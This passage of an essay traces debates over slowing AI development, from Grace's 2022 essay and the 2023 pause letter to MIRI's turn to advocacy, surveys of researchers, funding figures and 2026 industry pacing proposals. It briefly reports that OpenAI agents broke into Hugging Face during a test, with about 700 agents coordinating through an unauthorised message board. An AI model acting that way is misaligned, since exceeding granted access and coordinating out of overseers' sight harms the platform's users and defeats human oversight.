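Some people thought an effort to slow AI would fail even without China. Grace quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected regulation to fail because everyone likes research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He added that the attempt would make AI researchers see safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that restraint by the leading developers would only delay disaster, because suitable chips were everywhere and researchers kept publishing better algorithms. He expected five more developers to reach a dangerous level within two years of the first.

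Grace replied that societies often slow down valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, she wrote, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. Nuclear power and genetically modified food are other examples. A slowdown does not require a world treaty, she argued, because changes in funding, career choices, local laws or social approval can all reduce the amount of dangerous work. People don't eat sand because nobody benefits from it, she noted, and developers who understood the danger would likewise avoid building AI that would probably kill them.

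She also believed that persuading people was easier than researchers assumed. Drivers and a make-up artist had readily agreed with her that AI was dangerous. She guessed, while admitting she had little evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would be enough for a decent slowdown.

Her weakest argument is that ignorant regulators would do no harm because badly aimed rules usually slow all related work. Such rules could slow the whole field and still slow the most careful companies more than others, which was Alexander's worry.

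### Several proposals under one name

Miles Brundage, who then led policy research at OpenAI, commented within a day that the thesis of Grace's essay did not quite match its contents. She had counted many measures as slowing AI, from declining to work on AI to regulating the sale of chips. Brundage thought that limiting access to computing power, being careful about releasing products, agreeing on good practice and raising the alarm were "pretty diverse things", and that many were already happening. He wanted to use the phrase "slowing AI" only for reducing the rate at which AI capabilities improve.

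Brundage's narrower definition of slowing AI makes the charge of neglect easier to test. He thought many of Grace's replies defended AI policy in general, but he accepted that there was relatively little work on slowing AI as he defined it.

### Rejected or never considered

Researchers who considered a slowdown and judged it hopeless did not neglect it, even if they were wrong. Grace's charge therefore holds only if people failed to consider the option, and several people had considered and rejected it before 2022. Nick Beckstead argued in 2015 that faster AI might lower the total risk of catastrophe, because advanced AI could help with other dangers. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the common argument that blocking a technology is futile because somebody else will develop it, though Grace thinks he rejected that argument.

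In *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, Alexander wrote that the movement asked itself "a lot" why it did not oppose AI companies. He went through several alternatives, including an alliance with trade unions and privacy campaigners, and rules that would let only three large companies do advanced research, slowly. He later said of the essay that he was not sure Grace really disagreed with him.

But judging an option hard takes much less work than studying how to make it feasible. When Alexander asked AI policy specialists what their plan was, they told him things like "I think somebody else is working on the plan". By Grace's and Brundage's accounts, few people had worked on a slowdown in any detail, while a whole field had worked on alignment for years. Researchers had considered the general idea of a slowdown, so if they neglected it, they did so by not studying it in detail.

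Grace suspected that a "quasi-taboo" was part of the reason AI safety researchers had neglected slowing AI. The idea made people think of sabotage or terrorism, and admirers of technology disliked sounding like Luddites. Some also hoped that AI would arrive soon enough to extend their own lives. A taboo should weaken quickly once respected people discuss the subject, and interest did grow soon after Grace's essay. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT about three weeks before the essay appeared, so it is unclear from the timing how much the essay mattered.

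### The six-month pause

In 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking for research into making AI safe and beneficial. In March 2023, it published another that called for a *pause*, meaning a halt to training more capable AI systems for a set time or until developers meet certain conditions. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly.

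The letter has 31,810 signatures. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for computer science, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, advised on the text and signed it. Fortune (2023) reported that the first signatories included Elon Musk and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The Decoder also counted three DeepMind researchers.

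The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". Bill Gates declined because he didn't think asking one group to pause would solve the problem, and the investor Reid Hoffman called the letter virtue signalling. Timnit Gebru, who studies the harm that AI already does, was among the critics who thought the letter promoted a science fiction scenario at the expense of current problems.

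The Future of Life Institute answered objections to its proposed six-month pause in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It suggested that regulators could define "more powerful than GPT-4" by the total computation used in a training run. It argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and that work on future dangers did not rule out work on present ones. The institute believed that AI companies would like a pause but felt unable to stop alone. It accepted that its other proposals would take longer than six months, and hoped that the letter would build political support for them.

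A pause too short for other countries to catch up is also too short for much alignment research, so most of its value would have to come from what companies and governments agreed on during it. The letter called for the pause to be "public and verifiable" but did not explain how anyone would verify it.

The institute offered the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent. But the inventors of recombinant DNA had themselves signed the call for a moratorium, and they expected to resume work within months. Most signatories of the 2023 letter were asking other people to stop, and the companies carried on. Safety researchers and AI companies still cooperated after the letter. In May, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", but they did not call for a slowdown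 in it.

### Yudkowsky's reason for not signing

Some people declined to sign the letter calling for a six-month moratorium because they wanted far more. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for TIME, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that the moratorium was better than none but that the letter was "asking for too little". He argued that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years and that researchers would not get a second try.

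Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the largest computing clusters and track every advanced chip sold. He wrote that they should also be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter" by airstrike, including in a country that had not joined the agreement.

Readers of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site popular with people who work on AI risk, disagreed sharply about its plan. One thought it made sense for someone 99% sure of disaster, but was "absolutely insane" for the many experts who put the risk below 20%, because it might start a nuclear war. Another replied that any serious treaty relies on the threat of force, and a third pointed out that Israel had bombed unfinished or suspected nuclear sites in Iraq and Syria without starting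 a war. Neither country had nuclear weapons, so those strikes are weak evidence about what would happen if a datacentre were bombed in a country that does.

Other readers worried that the article would alienate people who were sympathetic to alignment research. One tested this by sending it to four friends outside the field. The first concluded that it made sense to slow AI drastically, while the second supported safeguards but found the article overwrought. Four friends are too few to generalise from, but hardly anyone had done even this much testing before deciding how the public would react.

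### MIRI turns from research to advocacy

Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky later decided that this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment. MIRI started an ambitious engineering programme in 2017 and announced in 2020 that the programme had "largely failed".

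In 2023, MIRI changed course again. Its *Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024) explained that its main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and that research would probably be a lower priority than policy and communications. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) attributed the change to growing pessimism about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hope for agreements between governments.

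MIRI wrote that it used to have much more hope in alignment than in an agreement to slow AI, despite little progress on alignment, because the difficulties of an agreement were so obvious. It had considered the option before rejecting it, but had hardly tested its assumption that officials and the public would not take the risk of extinction seriously. MIRI had mostly addressed technical audiences, and it was surprised when these other groups did take the risk seriously. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week, and the majority leader opened a US Senate forum by asking attendees how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was. Crutzen's critics had also relied on an untested prediction about how other people would respond.

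New evidence also explains MIRI's shift towards policy work. GPT-4 was more capable than some of MIRI's staff had expected, which left less time for alignment research. The shift therefore doesn't necessarily show that MIRI had neglected policy before, although earlier public outreach might have revealed sooner that people were receptive. Even after the shift, MIRI thought its policy work was "very unlikely to save us", though more likely to than its other plans.

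One member of staff disagreed. They thought MIRI was better at research than at politics, and wanted it to work on technical questions that regulators would need to answer, such as how to base safety standards on measurements. We would expect this preference if retraining is hard, since such work uses skills that alignment researchers already have. A reader of the announcement feared that MIRI would achieve little in politics but "succeed at dissuading people from doing technical research", which is the reverse of the usual concern that research crowds out coordination.

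In May 2024, MIRI published a *Communications Strategy* (MIRI, 2024) for persuading major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Meanwhile, it wanted governments and companies to build an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical controls needed for a sudden halt. MIRI planned to be blunt, while other organisations moderated their message to build coalitions. It claimed that many of those organisations' staff agreed with it in private but said something weaker in public, as one would expect of a subject that people still found risky to discuss. By the end of the year, MIRI was setting up new teams and had enough money for about two years (MIRI, 2024).

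### The 2025 book and the call for a ban

As part of MIRI's communications strategy, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published a short book for the general public in September 2025. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone and that governments must stop its development.

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped start the effective altruism movement, criticized the book. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered him in *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in the discussion that followed, MacAskill wrote that being able to slow AI later on would be "extremely valuable". So by 2025, a prominent opponent of the book also wanted governments to be able to slow AI. His disagreement with MIRI was about how likely disaster was and what to do immediately, which was not the dispute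 Grace had complained about.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. More than 134,000 people have signed, over four times as many as signed the 2023 letter. They include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, as well as political opponents such as Steve Bannon, a former strategist to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic again did not sign.

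The statement avoids some of the 2023 letter's problems. It sets no arbitrary six-month period and leaves existing products alone. But it doesn't specify which training runs would have to stop, so two people could sign it and disagree about whether a company had already gone too far. Like the warning about mirror bacteria, it calls for a ban on something nobody has made yet. However, several of the largest AI companies are openly trying to build superintelligence and would have to abandon that goal under a ban.

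## Staff, money and opinions in AI safety research

In 2022, Katja Grace complained that AI safety researchers neglected efforts to slow AI, basing this on her impression of the people around her. Since then, others have counted the field's staff, added up its grants and surveyed its members. Their results suggest that most alignment researchers would welcome a slowdown, but that only a few dozen people work at groups campaigning for one.

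### How many people work on AI safety

The most detailed headcount is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025). He estimated that about 600 people worked on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work, such as policy research, regulation and advocacy. These are full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time count as one. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. If both counts are right, the ratio of technical to non-technical workers fell from 3:1 to about 1.2:1 in three years.

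For each organisation, McAleese looked at the team page, LinkedIn and published research, then made "an intuitive guess". This method works best for small nonprofits that list their staff. At AI companies, he tried to count only people on teams that work full-time on safety or *interpretability* (research into what happens inside an AI model). He estimated 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

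These company figures are probably too low. One reader put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, and McAleese acknowledged that he could be missing many employees who work on safety some of the time. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff at four AI companies, or 3.4% of their employees, including about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Olson may have used a broader definition of safety work, but replacing McAleese's figure of 15 for OpenAI with her 200 would raise his technical total to almost 800 and the ratio to 1.6 to 1.

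McAleese also missed some organisations. Another reader thought dozens were missing, and McAleese replied that he had never come across the ones the reader named. A third reader noticed that McAleese's revisions had raised his estimates for past years, and suggested that the true technical figure for 2025 might be one and a half to two times his estimate.

The growth since 2022 is also uncertain, because McAleese included more organisations the second time. His table of non-technical organisations adds up to 489 people. Those founded before 2023 employ 294 of them, nearly three times his 2022 estimate for all non-technical work. Some of these organisations have grown, but he probably overlooked others in the earlier count. Policy research has clearly expanded, though. He found 45 researchers on Google Scholar who listed AI governance as a subject in 2022, and over 300 in 2025.

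*A Genealogy of AI Safety* traces the field's history through dated events. The share of events about foundations and strategy fell from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while the share about technical safety rose to about 60%. This seems to show the field moving the other way, but "foundations" includes the philosophical arguments with which the field began, so the decline doesn't show that work on agreements shrank.

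### Policy work and campaigns for a pause

A near-even split between technical and other staff might seem to refute Grace's charge. Most of the non-technical staff, however, do work that has little to do with slowing AI. Adding up McAleese's table by the labels he gave each organisation produces these totals:

| Type of organisation | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Governance | 223 |
| Research | 161 |
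| Advocacy | 79 |
| Forecasting | 20 |
| Support for whistleblowers and monitoring of AI companies | 6 |

The nine advocacy groups have different aims. Four campaign for a pause or a halt: PauseAI, with 20 people, the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, with 10 each, and MIRI, with 5. PauseAI wants an international pause, and ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Together these four have 45 people, about 4% of everyone McAleese counted. The European AI Office, which helps to enforce the EU's AI law, has 50 people.

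Campaigners could be counted differently. Some of the ten people counted at the Future of Life Institute may not belong in the total, because the institute does other things besides campaigning for a halt. The count of five for MIRI looks low after its turn to policy and communications. The Center for AI Safety, also labelled as advocacy, organised the 2023 statement on extinction, but that statement contained no call to slow down. The Future Society, with 18 people, mostly works on rules and standards for AI. Even if the true number of campaigners were twice as high, they would make up less than a tenth of the field.

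The total for 2022 would have been close to zero, because PauseAI and ControlAI were founded in 2023, and the Future of Life Institute and MIRI began calling for a pause or a halt that year. So Grace's impression was about right when she published it, at least for paid work.

The table is much less informative about research on how a slowdown would work than about campaigning for one. Some of the 40 people at the Centre for the Governance of AI may study agreements between governments, while others study company policies or forecasts. McAleese also has no category for verification research, so an engineer who works out how to detect a secret training run could appear under governance, AI security or miscellaneous technical research, or not at all.

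Whether 45 is too few depends on how valuable campaigning for a halt is compared with technical work. A split of 604 to 45 would be best if technical work mattered about 13 times as much, assuming the same diminishing returns as in the invented community of 98. Someone who thinks a halt is politically impossible could defend that ratio, but it would be harder to defend for someone who doubts that alignment research will succeed in time, unless they expect politicians, trade unions or other outsiders to do the campaigning.

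### Who gets the grants

Charitable funding has grown even faster than the number of staff. The largest funder in the field is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people). It expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026.

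Technical research seems to be receiving a growing share of this money. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), its grants for technical safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. If the two documents define technical safety in the same way, its share rose from 27% to 45%. Neither gives a separate total for policy, so we can't tell from them how the funder divides its money between technical work and coordination.

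Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. If a campaigner costs $200,000 a year, which is only a guess, the same money would pay all 45 campaigners for almost 18 years. However, as with desalting plants and treaties, the two kinds of work have different costs, since alignment researchers need expensive computing power.

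The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, lists the other large donors. Its figures are often best guesses, and it may count some money twice when one funder gives to another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
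| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is the only one of these five whose priorities, as described in the digest, include restricting AI. Its donor, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, wants to support work on speed limits, off-switches, liability laws and datacentre certification, along with some technical projects. The fund gave about 7% of the five funders' total in 2025 and will give under 2% in 2026 if the digest's forecasts are right. Other funders may pay for similar work without advertising it.

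The OpenAI Foundation is a clearer case of a funder whose interests conflict with a slowdown. It owns a large stake in OpenAI, and a pause would stop OpenAI from training larger models. The foundation's stated priorities for AI include biosecurity, cybersecurity and model safety, which are all worthwhile but don't require OpenAI to slow down. Research on undone science would predict this pattern, but one funder's first year of grants is too little evidence to confirm it.

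Lack of money doesn't explain every gap. In May 2026, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that the organisation wanted to help start dozens of new projects, including technology for verifying agreements. It had not received good applications for many of them, and it had too few staff to look for founders. A rich funder therefore wanted verification research but could not find enough people to do it. When the Pentagon wanted verification research in 1959, it could hire from the existing field of seismology, but AI verification has no comparable profession to draw on.

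Governments also employ people in this field. McAleese estimated that Britain's AI Security Institute had 75 staff, 50 of them in technical work, and that its American counterpart had 10. Including the European AI Office, the total is 135, three times the number at the four groups campaigning for a pause or halt. Most of the 135 government staff test AI models or implement existing rules.

### What alignment researchers want

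Alignment researchers are far more sympathetic to a slowdown than their jobs suggest. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, reported that roughly two thirds of about 125 alignment researchers supported pausing or slowing AI development. Most also doubted that alignment research was on track to succeed before the arrival of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people.

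The three worked for AE Studio, a technology company that does its own alignment research. They recruited nearly everyone through a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people have discussed AI risk for years, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. Readers of that forum who volunteer for a survey may be more worried about AI than their colleagues. Most respondents were under 30, and about 60% had spent less than two years in the field, although 18% said they were leading or helping to lead an organisation. The sample included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but the survey is best read as the views of one part of the field in spring 2024.

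Respondents were most enthusiastic about interpretability and *evaluations*, which are tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do. The question covered only technical research, so respondents could not choose a treaty, and their answers don't show whether they prefer technical fixes to agreements. Their preference matches where people work. Organisations that McAleese labelled as doing evaluations or interpretability employ 222 of the 604 technical staff in his figures, and other organisations do some of this work under different labels.

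Berg and colleagues also asked respondents to predict how others in the community would answer, and some predictions were badly wrong. Respondents expected the community to see safety research and advancing AI capabilities as incompatible, but most did not see them that way. If researchers also underestimate how many of their colleagues want a slowdown, they may keep quiet for fear of seeming extreme. MIRI's claim that people at other organisations agreed with it in private would be consistent with this, but the survey's main results don't establish whether researchers underestimate support for a slowdown.

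A second survey gives similar evidence. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts on when people should build AGI. They could answer "never", "eventually, but not soon", "soon, but not as fast as possible", or "as fast as possible". The safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided. But fewer than a dozen respondents were safety researchers, and most of them had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship, so the result adds only a little to the evidence from the AE Studio survey.

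### What other AI researchers want

Most people who do AI research don't work on safety, and they are much more evenly split. In October 2023, AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future:

| Preferred rate of progress | Much | Somewhat | Total |
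|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | 15.6% | 22.8% | 38.4% |
| Slower | 4.8% | 29.9% | 34.7% |
| Unchanged | – | – | 26.9% |

Slightly more respondents wanted faster progress than slower. They were told to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so Scott Alexander's worry about careless developers or China taking the lead didn't apply. About 65% still didn't choose a slower rate, so their reluctance must have had other causes, such as the benefits they expected from AI.

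The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%, and 38% of respondents put it at 10% or more. About 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, but only a minority wanted slower progress. Critics of technical communities would expect roughly this pattern, but the survey's definition of safety research included some policy work.

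The answers are also three years old, so "current speed" meant the speed in 2023, when the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Coefficient Giving reports that many experts now expect highly capable AI sooner, perhaps within a few years. People who were comfortable with the pace in 2023 might be less comfortable with it now.

A larger survey followed in June and July 2024. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server. Four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). This looks more favourable to restraint than the 2023 result, but the question was different. Someone who opposes maximum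 speed may be happy with the current speed.

The University College London team also asked an open question about what one thing worried respondents most about AI. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%. Only about 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. The speed of development was named by 1.6%, and 1.0% said they worried that progress might stall.

O'Donovan and colleagues use these answers to criticise the AI Impacts survey, which asked people to put a probability on extinction. They argue that this question treats researchers as forecasters and hides the variety of their concerns. But both surveys can be right, since someone can see a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about fraud or fake news. Two thirds of respondents also agreed that the creators of AI systems should be responsible for those systems' real-world effects, so the answers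 don't show that researchers reject rules.

Believing that AGI is inevitable may discourage interest in a slowdown. In the same survey, the 51% who agreed that AGI is inevitable were more likely than others to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry. The team's fuller report, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), adds that researchers wanted the public to be involved "downstream, not upstream", whereas a public vote on which systems anyone may build would be upstream.

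All these surveys had low response rates: 15% for AI Impacts, 10% for Field and under 8% for University College London. People with strong views in either direction may have been more likely to reply.

### Restraint that AI researchers already supported

AI researchers were open to some forms of coordination well before the debate about a pause. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 researchers who had papers at two leading conferences in autumn 2019. Of these, 59% supported a norm or policy of reviewing research for possible harm before publication. Such a rule would be a form of coordination, and it would burden the researchers themselves.

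They also trusted the institutions that might run an agreement. They rated their trust in various organisations to shape AI in the public interest on a scale from 0 to 3, giving the European Union an average of 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. The American public had given the United Nations 1.06 in an earlier survey. The researchers' answers suggest that the field was not hostile to international rules.

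Respondents felt most strongly about military work. About 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, and 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation took up such work. Some might not follow through, but technology workers had acted against military work before. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against a Pentagon project to analyse images, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

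Researchers were less interested in rivalry between governments. They rated reducing the risks of competition between the United States and China as the least important of 13 problems for companies and governments to manage, giving it 1.77 out of 3. The American public gave it 2.52. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the wording may explain the low rating, because respondents could have thought the risks were real but doubted that companies and governments would manage them well. Either way, most of these researchers did not regard US-China competition, the main obstacle to a worldwide slowdown, as a priority in 2019.

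### Wanting a slowdown and working on one

Roughly two thirds of one sample of alignment researchers favoured a pause or slowdown, while about 4% of AI safety staff work at groups that campaign for a pause or halt. The figures come from different groups of people in different years, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain.

A research community's focus on technical work doesn't prove that it neglects coordination. A specialist in machine learning may do more good by studying AI models than by lobbying ministers, even if she thinks lobbying is more important. Most of the American physicists polled in 1986 put arms control agreements first, and presumably most of them kept working in physics.

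The conclusions researchers draw from their own doubts are harder to defend. Berg and colleagues found that most respondents did not expect current alignment research to succeed in time, and recommended exploring more neglected technical approaches, which is AE Studio's speciality. They could equally have asked whether more people should work out how to achieve the slowdown that most respondents wanted, but they said only that the findings might help to guide policy. Grace complained about this habit of treating difficulty in alignment as a reason to try more alignment research.

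Lack of training is more likely to keep alignment researchers out of policy work than a learned belief that policy is none of their business. If they held that belief, fewer of them would say in the survey that they want a slowdown. Policy organisations want people who understand both AI and government, and at least a few governance fellowships have left places unfilled despite plenty of applicants. The supply of new people is likely to remain mostly technical. Research fellowships, most of them technical, were expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, compared with perhaps several hundred from policy and governance programmes.

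## The 2026 proposals from AI companies to pace development

In their statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help create ways of slowing AI down. *Pacing* means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without a full halt. By September, 1,386 people had signed the statement. Olson had counted only about 373 full-time safety staff at four AI companies, so most of the signatories probably have other jobs at these firms.

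In June, Anthropic said it wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as quoted in the blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026). In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The evaluation group METR later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

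### A request for tools

The signatories wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then improve faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Society might need more time, but each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

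The proposals did not yet ask anyone to slow down, and people could sign them for quite different reasons. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, commented that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Dean Ball, another signatory, wanted much less. In an exchange that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Ball said that most signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". The slowdown would be relative to the explosive progress they otherwise expected.

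The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki), Anthropic (Jared Kaplan), Meta AI (Shengjia Zhao) and Thinking Machines (John Schulman), as well as Shane Legg, Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also signed. Unlike most signatories of the 2023 pause letter, these scientists direct the research that a slowdown would restrict. The biologists who wrote the 1974 recombinant DNA letter were in a similar position, but they immediately postponed their own experiments, while the AI scientists gave up nothing by signing.

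Schulman wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. The AE Studio survey had found that alignment researchers sometimes badly misjudge their colleagues' opinions, and a public list of names corrects such mistakes with little effort. He also wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves, without waiting for the government. Signing a statement is a form of advocacy and does not replace the research that still has to be done.

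### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to build better AI, which he said had been driving much faster progress since about the summer. The other was the Hugging Face break-in. It did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet. Less serious incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and he urged every leading company to act as if the break-in had been its own.

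His plan had three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the access that an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support.
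3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its competitors did, and by November it had begun working with embedded evaluators. This step makes a promise to slow down easier to check, but doesn't slow development by itself. The steps that would do so all depend on other companies or governments.

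### What the time would have been for in 2023

Amodei still thinks that slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023, because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks another year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

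Grace had discussed a similar argument for saving any delay until later. It is plausible for alignment research, since researchers probably learn more about deception from a month with a model that deceives people than from a month with one that can't. But Amodei also says Anthropic has always devoted a substantial fraction of its efforts to studying and reducing AI risks. If researchers could learn almost nothing from the early models, much of that effort was wasted, and he doesn't seem to believe it was.

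The argument is much weaker for work on agreements. Lawyers did not need a more capable model to work out how competing companies could legally agree on limits, and engineers could already have studied how to detect a large training run. Amodei names public deliberation as another use of additional time, but that could have started in 2023. The July signatories complained that the tools for pacing don't exist, though three years of work might have produced some of them.

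But companies could have paid for that work while they kept training models. Amodei's objection to a six-month halt in 2023 is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the industry did so little to prepare for a later one.

### Fourteen days

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Under the testing and auditing principle, the government could block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

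The speed limit is the most specific proposal. Amodei distinguishes everyday uses of AI in research, such as writing code to filter data, from "full" self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement or understanding. To keep companies away from full self-improvement, he suggests making them wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait substantially.

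Anthropic's own commitment, which it describes as an experiment, is shorter. It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Amodei said the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security around its *weights*, the numbers someone would need to copy it. He said no particular security incident had prompted the delay.

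Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated how much time these measures would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median delays, with wide uncertainty around all of them:

| Waiting period after each new model | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
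|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days, as proposed for law | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days, as Anthropic promised | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The estimate for the legal waiting period is generous because it assumes that the period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Delaying the training run gains much less time, only two or three days in Lifland's model, because the company's research continues during the delay. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

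Amodei hoped that slowing down would give alignment researchers an extra year or two, but by these estimates the waiting period he wants in law would give them less than half a year. He can reply that an agency could lengthen the wait and that his fifth principle would add further limits. But the 14-day wait is the only limit Anthropic has accepted so far on using its new models to improve later ones, and it would need to be many times longer to produce the delay he wants.

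### OpenAI asks for rules

OpenAI's position also changed during the summer. Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had a shared set of safety standards. Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Sam Altman told staff OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories.

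In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety rules, voluntary industry standards in the meantime, and compatible international standards for deciding when development should slow or stop (Lehane, 2026). Lehane said that OpenAI would stop developing a system if it could not make the risk acceptable. The company also endorsed four California bills, some of which it had previously declined to support. Lehane attributed the change to "the recent jump in capabilities".

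The earlier proposals did not specify what to limit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Pachocki (2026) suggested using *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. The model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it assigns probability p to the correct token, its loss on that token is −ln p. Researchers average this loss over a long text. A lower loss means better predictions, and *perplexity* is another way of expressing the same quantity.

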